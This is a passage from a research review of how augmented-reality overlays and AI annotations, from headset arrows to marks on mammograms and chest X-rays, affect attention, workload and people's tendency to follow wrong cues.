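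Designers can also adjust how far away the overlay appears. Eyes need about 0.4 seconds to refocus between near and far, according to research Cardenas cites, so reading an overlay that appears much closer than the scene takes time even if the head stays still. In a second experiment, Cardenas placed the display at an apparent distance of 2 or 10 metres. The nearer display led to more close approaches when there were many islands, but it also looked bigger and covered more of the scene, which may explain the result.

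### Walking with Google Glass

*Into the Wild* (McKendrick, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2016) reports an early outdoor experiment that sent 20 people along four routes on a university campus, ten with Google Glass and ten with an iPhone. Both devices showed the same Google Maps view from above, with an arrow and written directions. The Glass group therefore still had to translate a map into the scene, and any advantage came from not having to look at a phone.

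While they walked, participants listened to short sequences of tones and counted how often one matched the sequence before it. This measures workload indirectly, because the more attention people need to find their way, the less they have left for the tones. The Glass group had about 1.7 times the odds of reporting the right number of matches.

The experimenters also told participants at certain points to be aware of their surroundings. About 30 seconds later, they asked whether participants had seen something, such as a playground or a tree wrapped in coloured yarn. The Glass and phone groups did about equally well. But each person answered only ten questions, and the results are compatible with the Glass group's odds of answering correctly being anywhere from less than half to about 1.6 times the phone group's. The test also didn't measure whether people notice things they aren't expecting,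 because the experimenters had told them to pay attention.

Participants also wore a headband meant to measure workload without interrupting them. It shone near-infrared light through the forehead to track blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, which is active when people hold things in memory. When people got the tones right, oxygenated blood fell in the Glass group, which McKendrick and colleagues interpret as less mental work. When people made errors, activity rose with Glass and mostly fell with the phone. But overall levels of oxygenated blood during the tone task did not differ significantly between the groups at any of the four sensor positions. The tone scores are stronger evidence that Glass reduced workload, but the groups were small and not fully random, because the researchers moved two people who had trouble seeing the Glass display into the phone group.

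Research on driving is similarly mixed. McKendrick and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers who texted with Glass had a lower workload than those who used a phone. Pascale, Sanderson and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of visual stimuli on monocular peripheral head-worn displays*, cite the same study as one of two in which drivers using a head-worn display kept their lane badly and were slower to brake in an emergency. Both can be true because texting with glasses may be easier than texting with a phone but still much worse than not texting.

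### Keeping information at the edge of view

Designers try to get the savings without the clutter by making overlays glanceable, which means that people can read them in a brief look without interrupting their main task. In 2020 Feiyu Lu, Doug Bowman and colleagues at Virginia Tech proposed "Glanceable AR", in which secondary information waits at the edge of vision until the wearer wants it. They compared three versions while people did two tasks at once:

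- With "eye-glance", the information is always on the display and the wearer only has to move their eyes.
- With "head-glance", it stays in a fixed place beside the body, and the wearer turns their head to see it.
- With "gaze-summon", looking towards the edge of the view brings it to the centre.

Eye-glance takes the least effort to use but always clutters the view. Head-glance keeps the view clear but requires a head turn, which seems to be a small drawback if Warden and colleagues' results also hold for people who are busy with something else. Gaze-summon also keeps the view clear, but an ordinary look may trigger the display by accident. This is usually called the Midas touch problem, and *Incidental Visualizations* (2026) lists it among the unsolved difficulties of glanceable displays.

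A more deliberate signal reduces false alarms but takes more effort. Virginia Tech's *Glanceable AR* describes a later experiment in which the signals included blinking twice within a second and staring at the content for a full second. People tried them both sitting at a desk and walking indoors. A second is a long time to stare at a widget on a busy pavement, because a pedestrian walks more than a metre in that time.

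The system can also decide how visible its content should be. Davari, Lu and Bowman (2022), in *Validating the Benefits of Glanceable and Context-Aware Augmented Reality*, propose showing content solidly when the wearer is alone and it covers nothing important. During a conversation, the content becomes transparent unless the wearer needs it. This avoids using one level of transparency for every situation, but it works only if the system correctly judges what is important.

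*Five-day research-in-the-wild observation of notifications on smartglasses* (Plabst, Plabst and colleagues, 2025) summarises several experiments that compared notification positions on the display. While walking, people noticed and understood notifications best at the bottom of the view. Another experiment supported using the middle or bottom centre for notifications people must not miss, and the middle right or top right for unimportant ones. During conversations, notifications in the centre of the view seemed the most urgent but also the most intrusive. People found notifications least intrusive when they appeared on the person they were talking to.

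Changing an overlay's content also helps. In their survey of smart glasses, Gao and colleagues describe one design that replaces much of the text in calendar notifications with familiar icons, and another that shows progress indicators around a conversation partner's face. They report that the second design reduced disruption to conversations.

### One eye and a faint signal

Information at the edge of view is useful only if the wearer notices when it changes. Pascale and colleagues tested this with 72 students, who compared the gaps in pairs of squares on a monitor while six small vertical bars appeared above and to the right. The bars were either on the same monitor or on the one-eye display of Google Glass. Occasionally one bar tilted, got brighter or did both for a fifth of a second, too briefly for anyone to look at it directly. The researchers matched the bars' size, position, colour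 and brightness across the two displays as closely as they could, and used a chinrest to keep the students' heads still.

The model that Pascale and colleagues fitted to the results implies roughly these detection rates for a typical student. "Near" means the bars were about 12 to 13 degrees from the squares, and "far" means about 25 to 26 degrees.

| Change in the bar | Monitor, near | Glass, near | Monitor, far | Glass, far |
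|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted only | 87% | 41% | 80% | 19% |
| Slightly brighter | 90% | 88% | 85% | 70% |
| White and tilted | 98% | 96% | 98% | 89% |

People usually noticed a faint change on a monitor but mostly missed it on Glass, while they noticed a strong change on either. Pascale and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that when the two eyes receive different images, the brain tends to briefly suppress one of them, and it may favour the image of whatever the person is looking at. Another is that the bars on Glass moved slightly whenever the head did, so people may have seen them as an object separate from the squares.

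In Kitamura and colleagues' experiment, covering one eye's view with a grey rectangle barely hid changes in a photograph. A one-eye display may hide less of the world because the brain can partly ignore it, but then the wearer can also miss what it shows. A faint warning that the AI is unsure would suit such a display poorly, particularly near the edge of the view.

People notice less on a head-worn display while they are moving. Pascale and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who watched for changes on a one-eye display while walking missed more of them and made more walking errors. In another, rock climbers noticed fewer words on a head-worn display while climbing than while sitting, unless a sound came with the word.

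Notifications don't always need sound, though. In *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (Raikwar, Borhani and colleagues, 2024), people prepared food for customers in a virtual kitchen. Visual-only notifications worked about as well as ones that also made a sound, but this wasn't true of every silent design. Cooking in a simulation is also much less demanding than climbing a rock face, so the result may not apply to climbing.

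### Five days of notifications

Plabst and colleagues had eight people, seven of them graduate students, wear Vuzix Z100 smart glasses outside the laboratory for five days. The glasses have a green display in the right lens and no camera. They showed every notification from the wearer's phone, even when the phone was set to "do not disturb". Participants received an average of 159 notifications a day, 99 of them while wearing the glasses. They kept short diaries and gave long interviews at the end.

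Six of the eight participants found notifications on the glasses more intrusive than on their phones and hard to ignore. One said that a phone could wait, but "with the glasses, I felt like I didn't have a choice". Lewis and Neider's participants could not fully ignore the words on Google Glass either.

Yet six of the eight said they often preferred the glasses, because they could see at once whether something was important and then leave the phone alone. One participant described picking up the phone to check a notification, seeing a meme from a sibling and losing 20 minutes. So a notification may take more attention on the glasses than on a phone, but the wearer may be distracted less over the whole day. A laboratory experiment that ends a few seconds after the notification would detect the extra attention it takes but miss the later distractions it prevents.

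Background clutter also made the display harder to read, and four participants often had to face a plain wall to read the text. This defeats much of the purpose of an overlay, because the wearer has to look away from the scene. Three participants liked having the full text of long messages but complained that it stayed in view and disturbed their concentration. Four would often have preferred an icon or a short snippet.

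Participants wanted the timing of notifications to depend on how important they were and on what the wearer was doing. One participant had to keep pressing a button to dismiss notifications while giving a presentation. Plabst and colleagues suggest showing urgent messages in full, showing less important ones as a short preview or only an icon, and leaving the rest on the phone. They did not vary the timing or test this scheme. The study had eight volunteers and no comparison group, so it is better evidence of the problems people run into than of how common those problems are.

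### Enough time to read, but enough to check?

A glance is enough for the time or a calendar reminder because these rarely need checking, but AI answers often do. Suppose someone with a headache looks at a box of tablets, asks how many they can take in a day, and sees "8" on the lens. They can read that in well under a second, but to check it they have to turn the box over, find the small print and make sure the glasses have recognised the right strength. The usual ways of making text glanceable could make people less likely to check, because an icon or a single number leaves no room for the source of the answer or any doubt about it.

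An overlay's label may be easier to check when the evidence is in view. Comparing a label with the object it describes requires both the display and the scene, and Warden and colleagues' meta-analysis found overlays faster for that sort of task. For example, a wearer can see the label on a valve and the number stamped beside it in one look. If the evidence is on the back of a box or on a website, checking is as much work as before, and people who will trust their memory to avoid a mouse click may well skip it.

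This is an inference, because the studies above measured speed, errors, workload and whether people noticed things, but not whether wearers checked an answer before accepting it. Researchers could measure this checking fairly directly with an eye-tracking headset. They could give wearers a mix of right and wrong answers, vary how far away the evidence is, and record how often people look at it before they act.

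## Do wearers follow a wrong cue more readily when it is drawn on the scene?

Wearers often follow a headset cue that marks the wrong object. In the three experiments with the clearest figures, people made a mistake on between half and nearly nine-tenths of the searches with a wrong cue. It is much less clear that they do this because the cue is drawn on the scene. Two of the experiments also included a small map fixed in one place on the display, and people went wrong about as often with the map.

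### Soldiers and hidden targets

Much of the early research was for the US Army. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) compared world-referenced and screen-referenced cues in a helmet display. The cues helped people find targets they expected but drew their attention away from ones they didn't. Warden's dissertation reviewing this research, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (2024), identifies the unexpected target as a nuclear weapon, the most important thing in the scene.

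In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had sixteen military personnel fly a simulated drone and look for camouflaged targets in the terrain below. The system cued some of the targets, and its cues were right either every time or 75% of the time. Again, cues helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable and people had learned that they might be wrong.

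Yeh and Wickens also varied how realistic the terrain looked, and people relied more on reliable cues when it looked more realistic. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, found no direct effect on trust from realism or from whether people steered the aircraft or just watched the route someone else had flown. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed terrain. Someone who can't make out a camouflaged target has a good reason to use a cue, however much they trust it.

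The terrain became more realistic, not the cue, so a comparison between displays is more relevant here. In *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), people looked for distant hidden targets while monitoring information on either a helmet display or a handheld one. When the display showed little else, the helmet version made cued targets easier to find, even if the cues were imprecise, but it didn't help with uncued targets. When the display also showed irrelevant information, people did worse with the helmet than with the handheld display.

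Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, describe a result that nearly answers the question. Soldiers received cues that were right 85% of the time, either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a helmet display. They did better with the helmet arrow than with the handheld display when the cue was right, and worse when it pointed to something that wasn't a target. Warden and colleagues cite the 2001 paper for this, but the handheld display suggests that they mean the 2003 one. The arrow was on the head, pointed at a place in the world and needed no translation from a map, and any of these differences could have made soldiers follow it.

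### An arrow, a map and a picture

Warden and colleagues' own experiment separates some of these differences. They built 48 objects from five toy bricks each and spread them over the floor, a table and a shelf in a half-circle around a chair. Each of 56 students sat in the chair wearing a HoloLens 2. Before each search, the headset showed a picture of one object for five seconds. The student then had to find that object in the room, look straight at it and press a button.

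Each student did twelve searches without help and twelve with each of three cues:

- A green arrow pointed to the object however the student turned their head, and became a circle once they were looking at it.
- A minimap, fixed in place on the display, showed all the objects from above with a yellow box around the right one.
- A picture of the object, also fixed on the display, stayed in view throughout the search but gave no hint of where the object was.

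For half of the students, the cues were always right. For the other half, they were wrong on two of the twelve searches with each cue (17%). On those searches, the room contained a lookalike instead of the object from the opening picture. The lookalike differed from that object in two respects, such as colour and shape, and both the arrow and the minimap led to it. Students were supposed to select a plain blue block, which meant "object not present". The researchers told these students that the cues might not be perfectly reliable, but never told them whether an answer was right.

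Warden and colleagues predicted search times with a simple model. Suppose there are *n* other objects in the room and it takes *T* seconds to look at one and rule it out. On average, people find the target after inspecting half of them. Let *a* be the time they need to confirm that they have the right object and respond. The predicted times are then:

- No cue: *a* + *nT*/2
- Arrow: *a* + *T*
- Minimap: *a* + *T* + the time it takes to translate the map into the room
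- Picture: *a*′ + (*n* − *x*)*T*/2

In the last formula, *x* is the number of objects that people can dismiss without inspecting them, for example because they are the wrong colour. The confirmation time *a*′ is probably longer than *a*, because people who have a picture in view can compare it with the object in detail.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, with 32 objects and cues that were always right, the arrow cut the average search from about 10 seconds to about 5. The first two formulas differ by 15*T* (half of 32, less the one object that people still inspect), so *T* is about a third of a second and *a* is about 4.7 seconds. With an arrow, then, nearly all the remaining time is *a*, which includes checking. People no longer have to search for the object, but they still have to decide how carefully to look at it.

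In the 2023 experiment, students were fastest with the arrow. They took about 2 seconds longer with the minimap and about 15 seconds longer with the picture, which made the picture slower than having no cue. All three cues improved accuracy over the 65% that students managed unaided, even in the group whose cues were sometimes wrong.

Students also made mistakes when the arrow was always right. They averaged 92%, although following it every time would have given them 100%. Some of them evidently rejected correct cues, or at least failed to act on them.

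When the cue was wrong, accuracy with the arrow fell from 89% to 13%. With the picture, it fell from 80% to 43%. (One sentence in the paper gives 57% for the picture, but the paper also reports an error rate of about 60%, and says that students overrode 23% of wrong cues overall. Both fit 43%.)

Students did about as badly with the minimap as with the arrow. The minimap was a small diagram that stayed in one place on the display, and students had to work out which part of the room it showed, but they still followed it to the wrong object. This is a problem for the idea that people follow a cue because it is drawn on the scene. Indicating a location seems to matter more than being attached to it.

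The position of the cues on the display had no overall effect on speed or accuracy either. They were in the centre of the view in half of the searches and about 13 degrees lower in the other half. But Warden and colleagues showed every cue in a headset, so the experiment can't rule out that people would have been more sceptical of the same minimap on a phone.

### Why was the wrong arrow so hard to reject?

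Students who followed a wrong arrow took about 11 seconds on average, while those who correctly overrode one took about 41. Warden and colleagues conclude that most students followed wrong cues blindly, because they answered about as quickly as with perfect cues. But the experiment's design also made overriding a cue unusually laborious.

To say that an object is not in the room, a careful person has to inspect everything in it. The model's prediction for that is *a* + *nT*, because there is no target to end the search halfway. Warden and colleagues estimate *T* at about 0.4 seconds in this experiment, so inspecting 48 objects once would take about 19 seconds, plus the time to confirm. Someone who went round twice to be sure would get close to 41. Outside the laboratory, the right object is often nearby, and a person who doubts an arrow can stop looking as soon as they find it. (The 41 seconds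 is also a rough figure. With 28 students and two wrong arrows each, an accuracy of 13% means that only about seven answers were correct.)

Students with the arrow or the minimap also had to check the object against their memory of a picture that had disappeared before the search began. The lookalike nearly matched that picture, and the cue had indicated it. With the picture still in view, they could compare it with the object directly.

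A bigger problem with comparing the arrow and the picture is that only the arrow was wrong on the "wrong" searches. It pointed to the lookalike, while the picture still showed the object students were supposed to find, though that object was absent. Students who saw the picture and chose the lookalike had either mistaken it for the target or given up, but they had not followed a false cue. So the gap between 13% and 43% measures the difference between a misleading cue and an accurate but unhelpful one, not how much more readily people follow wrong advice in one form than in another.

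Warden and colleagues recognise part of this, attributing only half of the errors with the picture to automation bias because people make mistakes on about 30% of unaided searches. But they don't make the same deduction for the arrow and minimap, and attribute nearly all of those errors to automation bias. The fairest baseline would be how often students with no cue picked a lookalike when the real object was missing, but the paper reports only their accuracy over all unaided searches. It is therefore uncertain how many errors the wrong arrows caused. They very probably caused many, since it is hard to believe that unaided students would have chosen one particular object out of 48 nearly nine times in ten.

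### How reliable does the arrow need to be?

The arrow is more accurate than the picture when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong, so the better choice depends on how often it is right. If *r* is the cue reliability, and the accuracy rates from the experiment hold at every reliability, the expected accuracies are:

- Arrow: 0.89*r* + 0.13(1 − *r*)
- Picture: 0.80*r* + 0.43(1 − *r*)

They are equal when 0.09*r* = 0.30(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 0.30/0.39, or about 77%.

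| Cues that are right | Accuracy with arrow | Accuracy with picture |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 65% |
| 77% | 71% | 71% |
| 83% | 76% | 74% |
| 95% | 85% | 78% |

At the experiment's 83% reliability, the arrow and the picture are nearly tied on accuracy. The arrow is about 15 seconds faster, so most people would choose it unless a mistake would be serious. On the same assumption, the arrow has to be right more than about 68% of the time to beat unaided search, and the picture more than about 59%.

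The calculation is sensitive to the figures for wrong cues, which come from only 56 searches per cue. If the picture's accuracy were 57%, as in the stray sentence, the break-even point would be 83% instead of 77%. If people rejected 20% of wrong arrows instead of 13%, the break-even point would be about 72%.

The assumption that the rates stay the same is also doubtful. In Yeh and Wickens's drone experiment, people used cues less when the cues were less reliable. Someone whose arrow is wrong one time in three would presumably reject more wrong arrows than the students did, but they would also reject more right ones, and it isn't obvious which change would matter more. With very reliable cues, accuracy with wrong arrows could fall below 13%, because a wearer who has followed 200 correct arrows in a row has little reason to inspect the next one.

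The type of mistake matters too, since false icons harmed performance more than missing ones in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018). The study simulated overlay icons on an ordinary screen. Its 140 participants clicked on every tank they could find in pictures of grassland, helped by tank icons that were right between 25% and 100% of the time. For some participants, the errors were tanks with no icon, and for others they were houses with a tank icon above them.

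This makes sense for a search with many targets. If the system marks three tanks out of ten, it saves the person some work without misleading them, provided they keep looking for the other seven. Monfort and colleagues cite research in which a system that missed as many as 70% of targets still helped. In Warden and colleagues' experiment, all the wrong arrows marked something that was not the target, which is the more harmful kind of error. The 77% figure therefore doesn't apply to a hazard detector that mostly errs by missing hazards.

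Monfort and colleagues also asked participants about trust and workload. The type of error and the distance to the target strongly affected performance but had weaker effects on these ratings. People may therefore not notice how much a faulty overlay is hurting their performance.

### A detector that made its own mistakes

In the experiments with brick objects and drones, the researchers decided which cues would be wrong. Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine. A real AI system may make different mistakes. It might fail in bad light or confuse two objects that no person would mix up, and its cues can change as it receives more input.

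Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, therefore used a real object detector, a small neural network called YOLOv5-Nano. They trained it only on computer-generated images of 40 brick objects. In the experiment, it received video from a camera on the front of a Varjo XR-3 headset, which shows wearers the room by video. A 3D arrow pointed to the object the detector had picked out. If that object was wrong, the arrow could move to the right one once it came into the camera's view.

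The arrow was right 88.9% of the time for 25 participants. Another 28 had an arrow that was always right, because the system already knew where everything was. The researchers told everyone that the system might fail. Each person searched for all 40 objects twice, once with the arrow and once without it, in either order.

| Group | Accuracy without arrow | Accuracy with arrow | Time without arrow | Time with arrow |
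|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect arrow | 88.5% | 98.8% | 9.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Real detector | 89.6% | 90.7% | 9.7 s | 8.3 s |

The perfect arrow made people more accurate and more than twice as fast. The real detector had an 11% error rate, which removed nearly all of this benefit. People using it saved a little over a second and were not significantly more accurate than they had been on their own.

Raikwar's dissertation reports that participants followed 88 of the 112 wrong arrows (79%), and that their accuracy was 88.3% when the arrow was right and 33.1% when it was wrong. These figures are not fully consistent. The 33.1% may be an average over people, some of whom saw more wrong arrows than others, which would explain why it is higher than the 21% of wrong arrows that participants didn't follow. But the 88.3% must be too low, because overall accuracy with the arrow was 90.7%, and an average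 can't be higher than both of its parts. These discrepancies don't change the main result that participants followed the detector in most of its mistakes.

People didn't always follow a wrong arrow blindly. Searches took 7.3 seconds on average when the arrow was right and 16.3 when it was wrong. Raikwar and colleagues think that people often suspected a wrong arrow and looked for the right object, but by then remembered it poorly and followed the arrow after all. That is over-reliance but not quite automation bias, because they had tried to check. Telling these people to be more careful would probably do little good, and they would be better off seeing the picture again.

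People got about a third of the searches with wrong arrows right in Raikwar and colleagues' experiment, compared with 13% in Warden and colleagues'. This suggests that automation bias was weaker with a real detector than in the scripted experiment, although Raikwar and colleagues conclude the opposite. The difference is unlikely to come from the detector alone. In Raikwar and colleagues' experiment, all 40 objects were in the room, so people who rejected an arrow could find the right one. Nobody had chosen the wrong objects for their resemblance to the target, and people were much better at the task unaided. The experiment gives good evidence that people follow an AI system's real mistakes as well as invented ones. It used only one type of cue, so it can't show whether people followed the arrows because they were drawn on the scene.

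### Do better cues do more harm?

Warden and colleagues interpret their results as a case of the "lumberjack" principle, which holds that the better an aid is when it is right, the larger the loss when it is wrong. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The principle is plausible because a very good aid saves people the most effort, so they have the most to gain by not checking it and the least experience of catching its errors.

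If the principle holds for overlays, making a cue easier to follow would also make its mistakes worse. The comparison between the arrow and the minimap does not fit the principle well. The minimap was slower than the arrow and somewhat less accurate overall, so people should have followed it less when it was wrong, but they followed it about as often. The comparison between the arrow and the picture seems to support the principle, since the arrow was the better aid when right, and accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when it was wrong, compared with 37 for the picture. But this comparison is less fair, because the picture wasn't really wrong and it helped people check.

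Warden's dissertation tested the principle again with more cues. In the headset experiment, 33 people wore a HoloLens 2 and looked for objects in a virtual landscape about six metres wide, displayed in front of them. The cues included a line from the centre of the view to the target, arrows, a highlight around the object and a minimap. In half of the experiment, one cue in six was wrong, and this time the real target was always elsewhere in the landscape.

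People made errors on about 51% of searches when the cue was wrong, 3% when it was right and 25% when there was no cue. A wrong cue therefore roughly doubled the error rate compared with no cue, which is a reasonable baseline because the target was present every time.

The line was the best single cue. When cues were perfect, people found targets in an average of 2.9 seconds with the line and 7.4 with the minimap. Warden found no significant difference between the line, one of the arrows and the minimap in how much accuracy people lost when the cue was wrong, although by the lumberjack principle the line, as the most helpful cue, should have done the most damage. The line and the arrow were world-referenced and the minimap was screen-referenced, so this is a second experiment in which attaching the cue to the scene made no clear difference.

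This is not a strong test, though, because each person saw a wrong version of each cue only once, which gives 33 searches per cue. It could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between the line and the minimap. The line seems to have been much more useful than the minimap and probably not much more dangerous.

Warden also tested pairs of cues, such as an arrow that gives the general direction and a highlight around the object. Pairs help in a headset because the display is narrow, covering 43 degrees in the HoloLens 2. Wearers can't see a highlight further to the side until they turn towards it, and the arrow shows them which way to turn. When cues were always right, pairs cut the error rate from 6.1% to 1.6%.

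When the cues were wrong, pairs were no worse than single cues in the headset experiment, but they were worse in another experiment, in which 40 people moved along a path in virtual reality. Across those two experiments and a third on a desktop screen, wrong cues led to slightly more errors when they came in pairs (0.15 of a standard deviation), as the lumberjack principle predicts. This may be because two cues pointing to the same object feel like two opinions, although both come from the same faulty guess.

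The dissertation also argues that automation bias grew as the task became more realistic, from the desktop to the headset to virtual reality. This is its closest comparison of how much people defer in a headset and at a screen. The gap between right and wrong cues did widen in that order, but the searches also got harder. Without cues, people made errors on about 13% of searches at the desktop, 25% in the headset and 45% in virtual reality. Compared with no cue, a wrong cue raised the error rate by about 26 percentage points in the headset but only about 10 in the more realistic virtual reality setting.

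Warden suggests that the headset's narrow display may itself have made people defer to cues, because they couldn't see the alternatives in their peripheral vision. That could well be true of this experiment, where the landscape was virtual and disappeared beyond the edge of the display. It would matter less for someone wearing glasses on a real street, who can see the street around the lens.

The dissertation also tested for the effect that worried the Army's researchers. A rarer, high-priority object appeared in one search out of six, and people had instructions to select it before anything else. In the headset, they missed it about 65% of the time, whether or not the ordinary target had a cue. The difference was not significant even when all three experiments were combined. The cues may still have drawn some attention away, since misses were somewhat more common with them in each experiment,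 but most of the misses would have happened without them.

Some of Warden's pairs combined a cue to the target's location with a picture of the target, which would let people check the cued location without relying on memory. With perfect cues in the headset, adding the picture cut errors from 7.1% to 3.0% for one arrow and from 4.6% to 4.2% for the highlight. Warden left the pictures out of the analysis of wrong cues because people search differently with a picture, so the study doesn't show whether a picture beside the arrow would have helped people reject a wrong cue.

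## How do AI marks on medical images change what clinicians see and accept?

Medical imaging has the most research on AI annotations placed directly on the evidence. These are usually boxes or circles around suspicious spots, or heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's result. Researchers can study these marks more easily than arrows in a headset because hospitals already use the software, and biopsies or years of follow-up show which patients had cancer. They can also show the same old scan to many doctors, with right or wrong marks, without harming anyone.

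A radiologist at a monitor has an easier job than someone wearing a headset, because the image holds still, the radiologist has years of training in reading it, and there is nothing else to watch. If radiologists accept wrong marks even then, wearers with less skill and less time probably will too. A reassuring result from radiology is weaker evidence about headsets, where the same mark could do more harm.

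Doctors can make errors of omission, by missing a cancer that the AI left unmarked, and errors of commission, by acting on a mark around healthy tissue. The two are harder to tell apart when the software labels a whole image "normal", because a doctor who then misses a cancer has also followed wrong advice.

### Cancers without a mark

Before the current AI systems, hospitals used computer-aided detection (CAD) software to mark suspicious spots on images. Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched images with an artificial version of CAD. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, people spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest less completely. The marks helped them find marked targets but made them worse at finding unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

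A mark may also make people stop searching too soon. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), people looked for a hard-to-find target while a red circle sometimes marked the wrong item. A wrong circle made people give up earlier and miss more targets when the circles were usually right, but not when they were often wrong. This fits the lumberjack principle.

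Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found that readers detected far fewer of the cancers a commercial AI product missed when they used it than when they worked without it. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found ten without AI (71%) and five or six with it (39%). With AI, readers' eyes also stopped on slightly fewer spots per second in these cases (0.44 instead of 0.47).

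But everyone read without AI first, and readers also wrongly flagged fewer healthy women the second time. They may have become more reluctant to flag anything, so the missing marks may not explain the whole drop. An older experiment avoided this problem by giving CAD to only one of two groups of readers. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers with CAD recognised it, compared with 46% of those without (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*).

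*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which twelve Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, they looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). They were also more accurate, and reading time stayed at about 30 seconds per mammogram.

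That looks like a more efficient search, but the experiment could hardly show what radiologists lose by looking at less of the image, because the AI didn't give any of the 75 cancers its lowest risk rating. One hint comes from a 50-year-old woman with cancer, whom the AI rated as only an intermediate risk. Eight of the twelve radiologists recalled her for further tests when they read without AI, and four did with it.

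Gommers's next experiment deliberately included more of the AI's mistakes. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms under three conditions, in varying order: without AI, with marks that appeared when they pressed a button, and with marks shown from the start. In both AI conditions, they immediately saw the AI's overall risk category for each woman.

The AI was wrong on 48 of the mammograms. In this group, radiologists working without AI gave a cancer a higher suspicion score than a normal image only 38% of the time. This is below the 50% expected by chance, presumably because people tend to misread the same images as the software. With AI, the figure fell to 23% when marks appeared on request and 21% when they appeared immediately. On the 102 mammograms that the AI got right, the figure rose from 90% without AI to 97% in both conditions.

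Gommers's percentages imply that the AI missed nine cancers, so nine radiologists made 81 readings of them. They recalled the woman in 22 of those readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with immediate marks. These differences are not statistically significant, and the gap between 16 and 10 is probably chance. The software marks only spots that score above a threshold, so it had no marks to show on these nine mammograms. If the AI misled the radiologists in these cases, it did so by rating the whole examination as low risk.

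### Marks on healthy tissue

The best-known experiment on wrong advice in mammography is from 2023, by Dratsch and colleagues. The advice was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

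| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each drop is the difference between performance with correct advice and with wrong advice, so part of it comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists erred more than half the time.

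Experience seems to have protected doctors from false AI marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without an AI that marked the scans directly. Inexperienced readers rated scans with a false mark "unremarkable" in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

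False marks don't always lead to false alarms. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, among healthy women whose images the AI had falsely marked, the typical reader correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI drew three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, but only two did when they could see the marks. A mark with a low score may reassure a reader who was already worried about that spot.

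Radiologists may also find it easier to overrule software than a colleague. In some screening programmes, a second radiologist checks the first one's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first opinion was wrong, the second radiologist had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if that opinion came from AI rather than a person.

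### The same advice, presented differently

To find out whether marking the image makes doctors defer more to AI, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change how they present it. Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three of the sessions, each X-ray came with the label "Normal" or "Abnormal" from a fictitious AI system. Each X-ray's label was the same in all three sessions, and the labels were wrong for 12 patients.

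Between sessions, the researchers changed whether radiologists believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and whether a box outlined the suspicious region. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for not fully believing the cover story.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was wrongly "Normal" | Unneeded CT scans when it was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
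| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers in the session with boxes than in the equivalent session without them. None of these cancers had a box, though, because boxes appeared only when the AI result was "Abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the improvement, since the session with boxes always came last, after everyone had read each X-ray three times. The improvement also amounts to only two or three decisions, across four such cancers and five radiologists.

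When a box outlined healthy tissue on an X-ray, it did not significantly change how often radiologists ordered a scan. They ordered significantly more unneeded scans when they thought the AI's result would stay on file than when they thought it would not be kept. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its result is on record.

In a larger experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. In half of the design, the explanation for the advice was a box around each region behind the diagnosis. In the other half, it was a typical example of the suggested disease, shown next to the patient's X-ray with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

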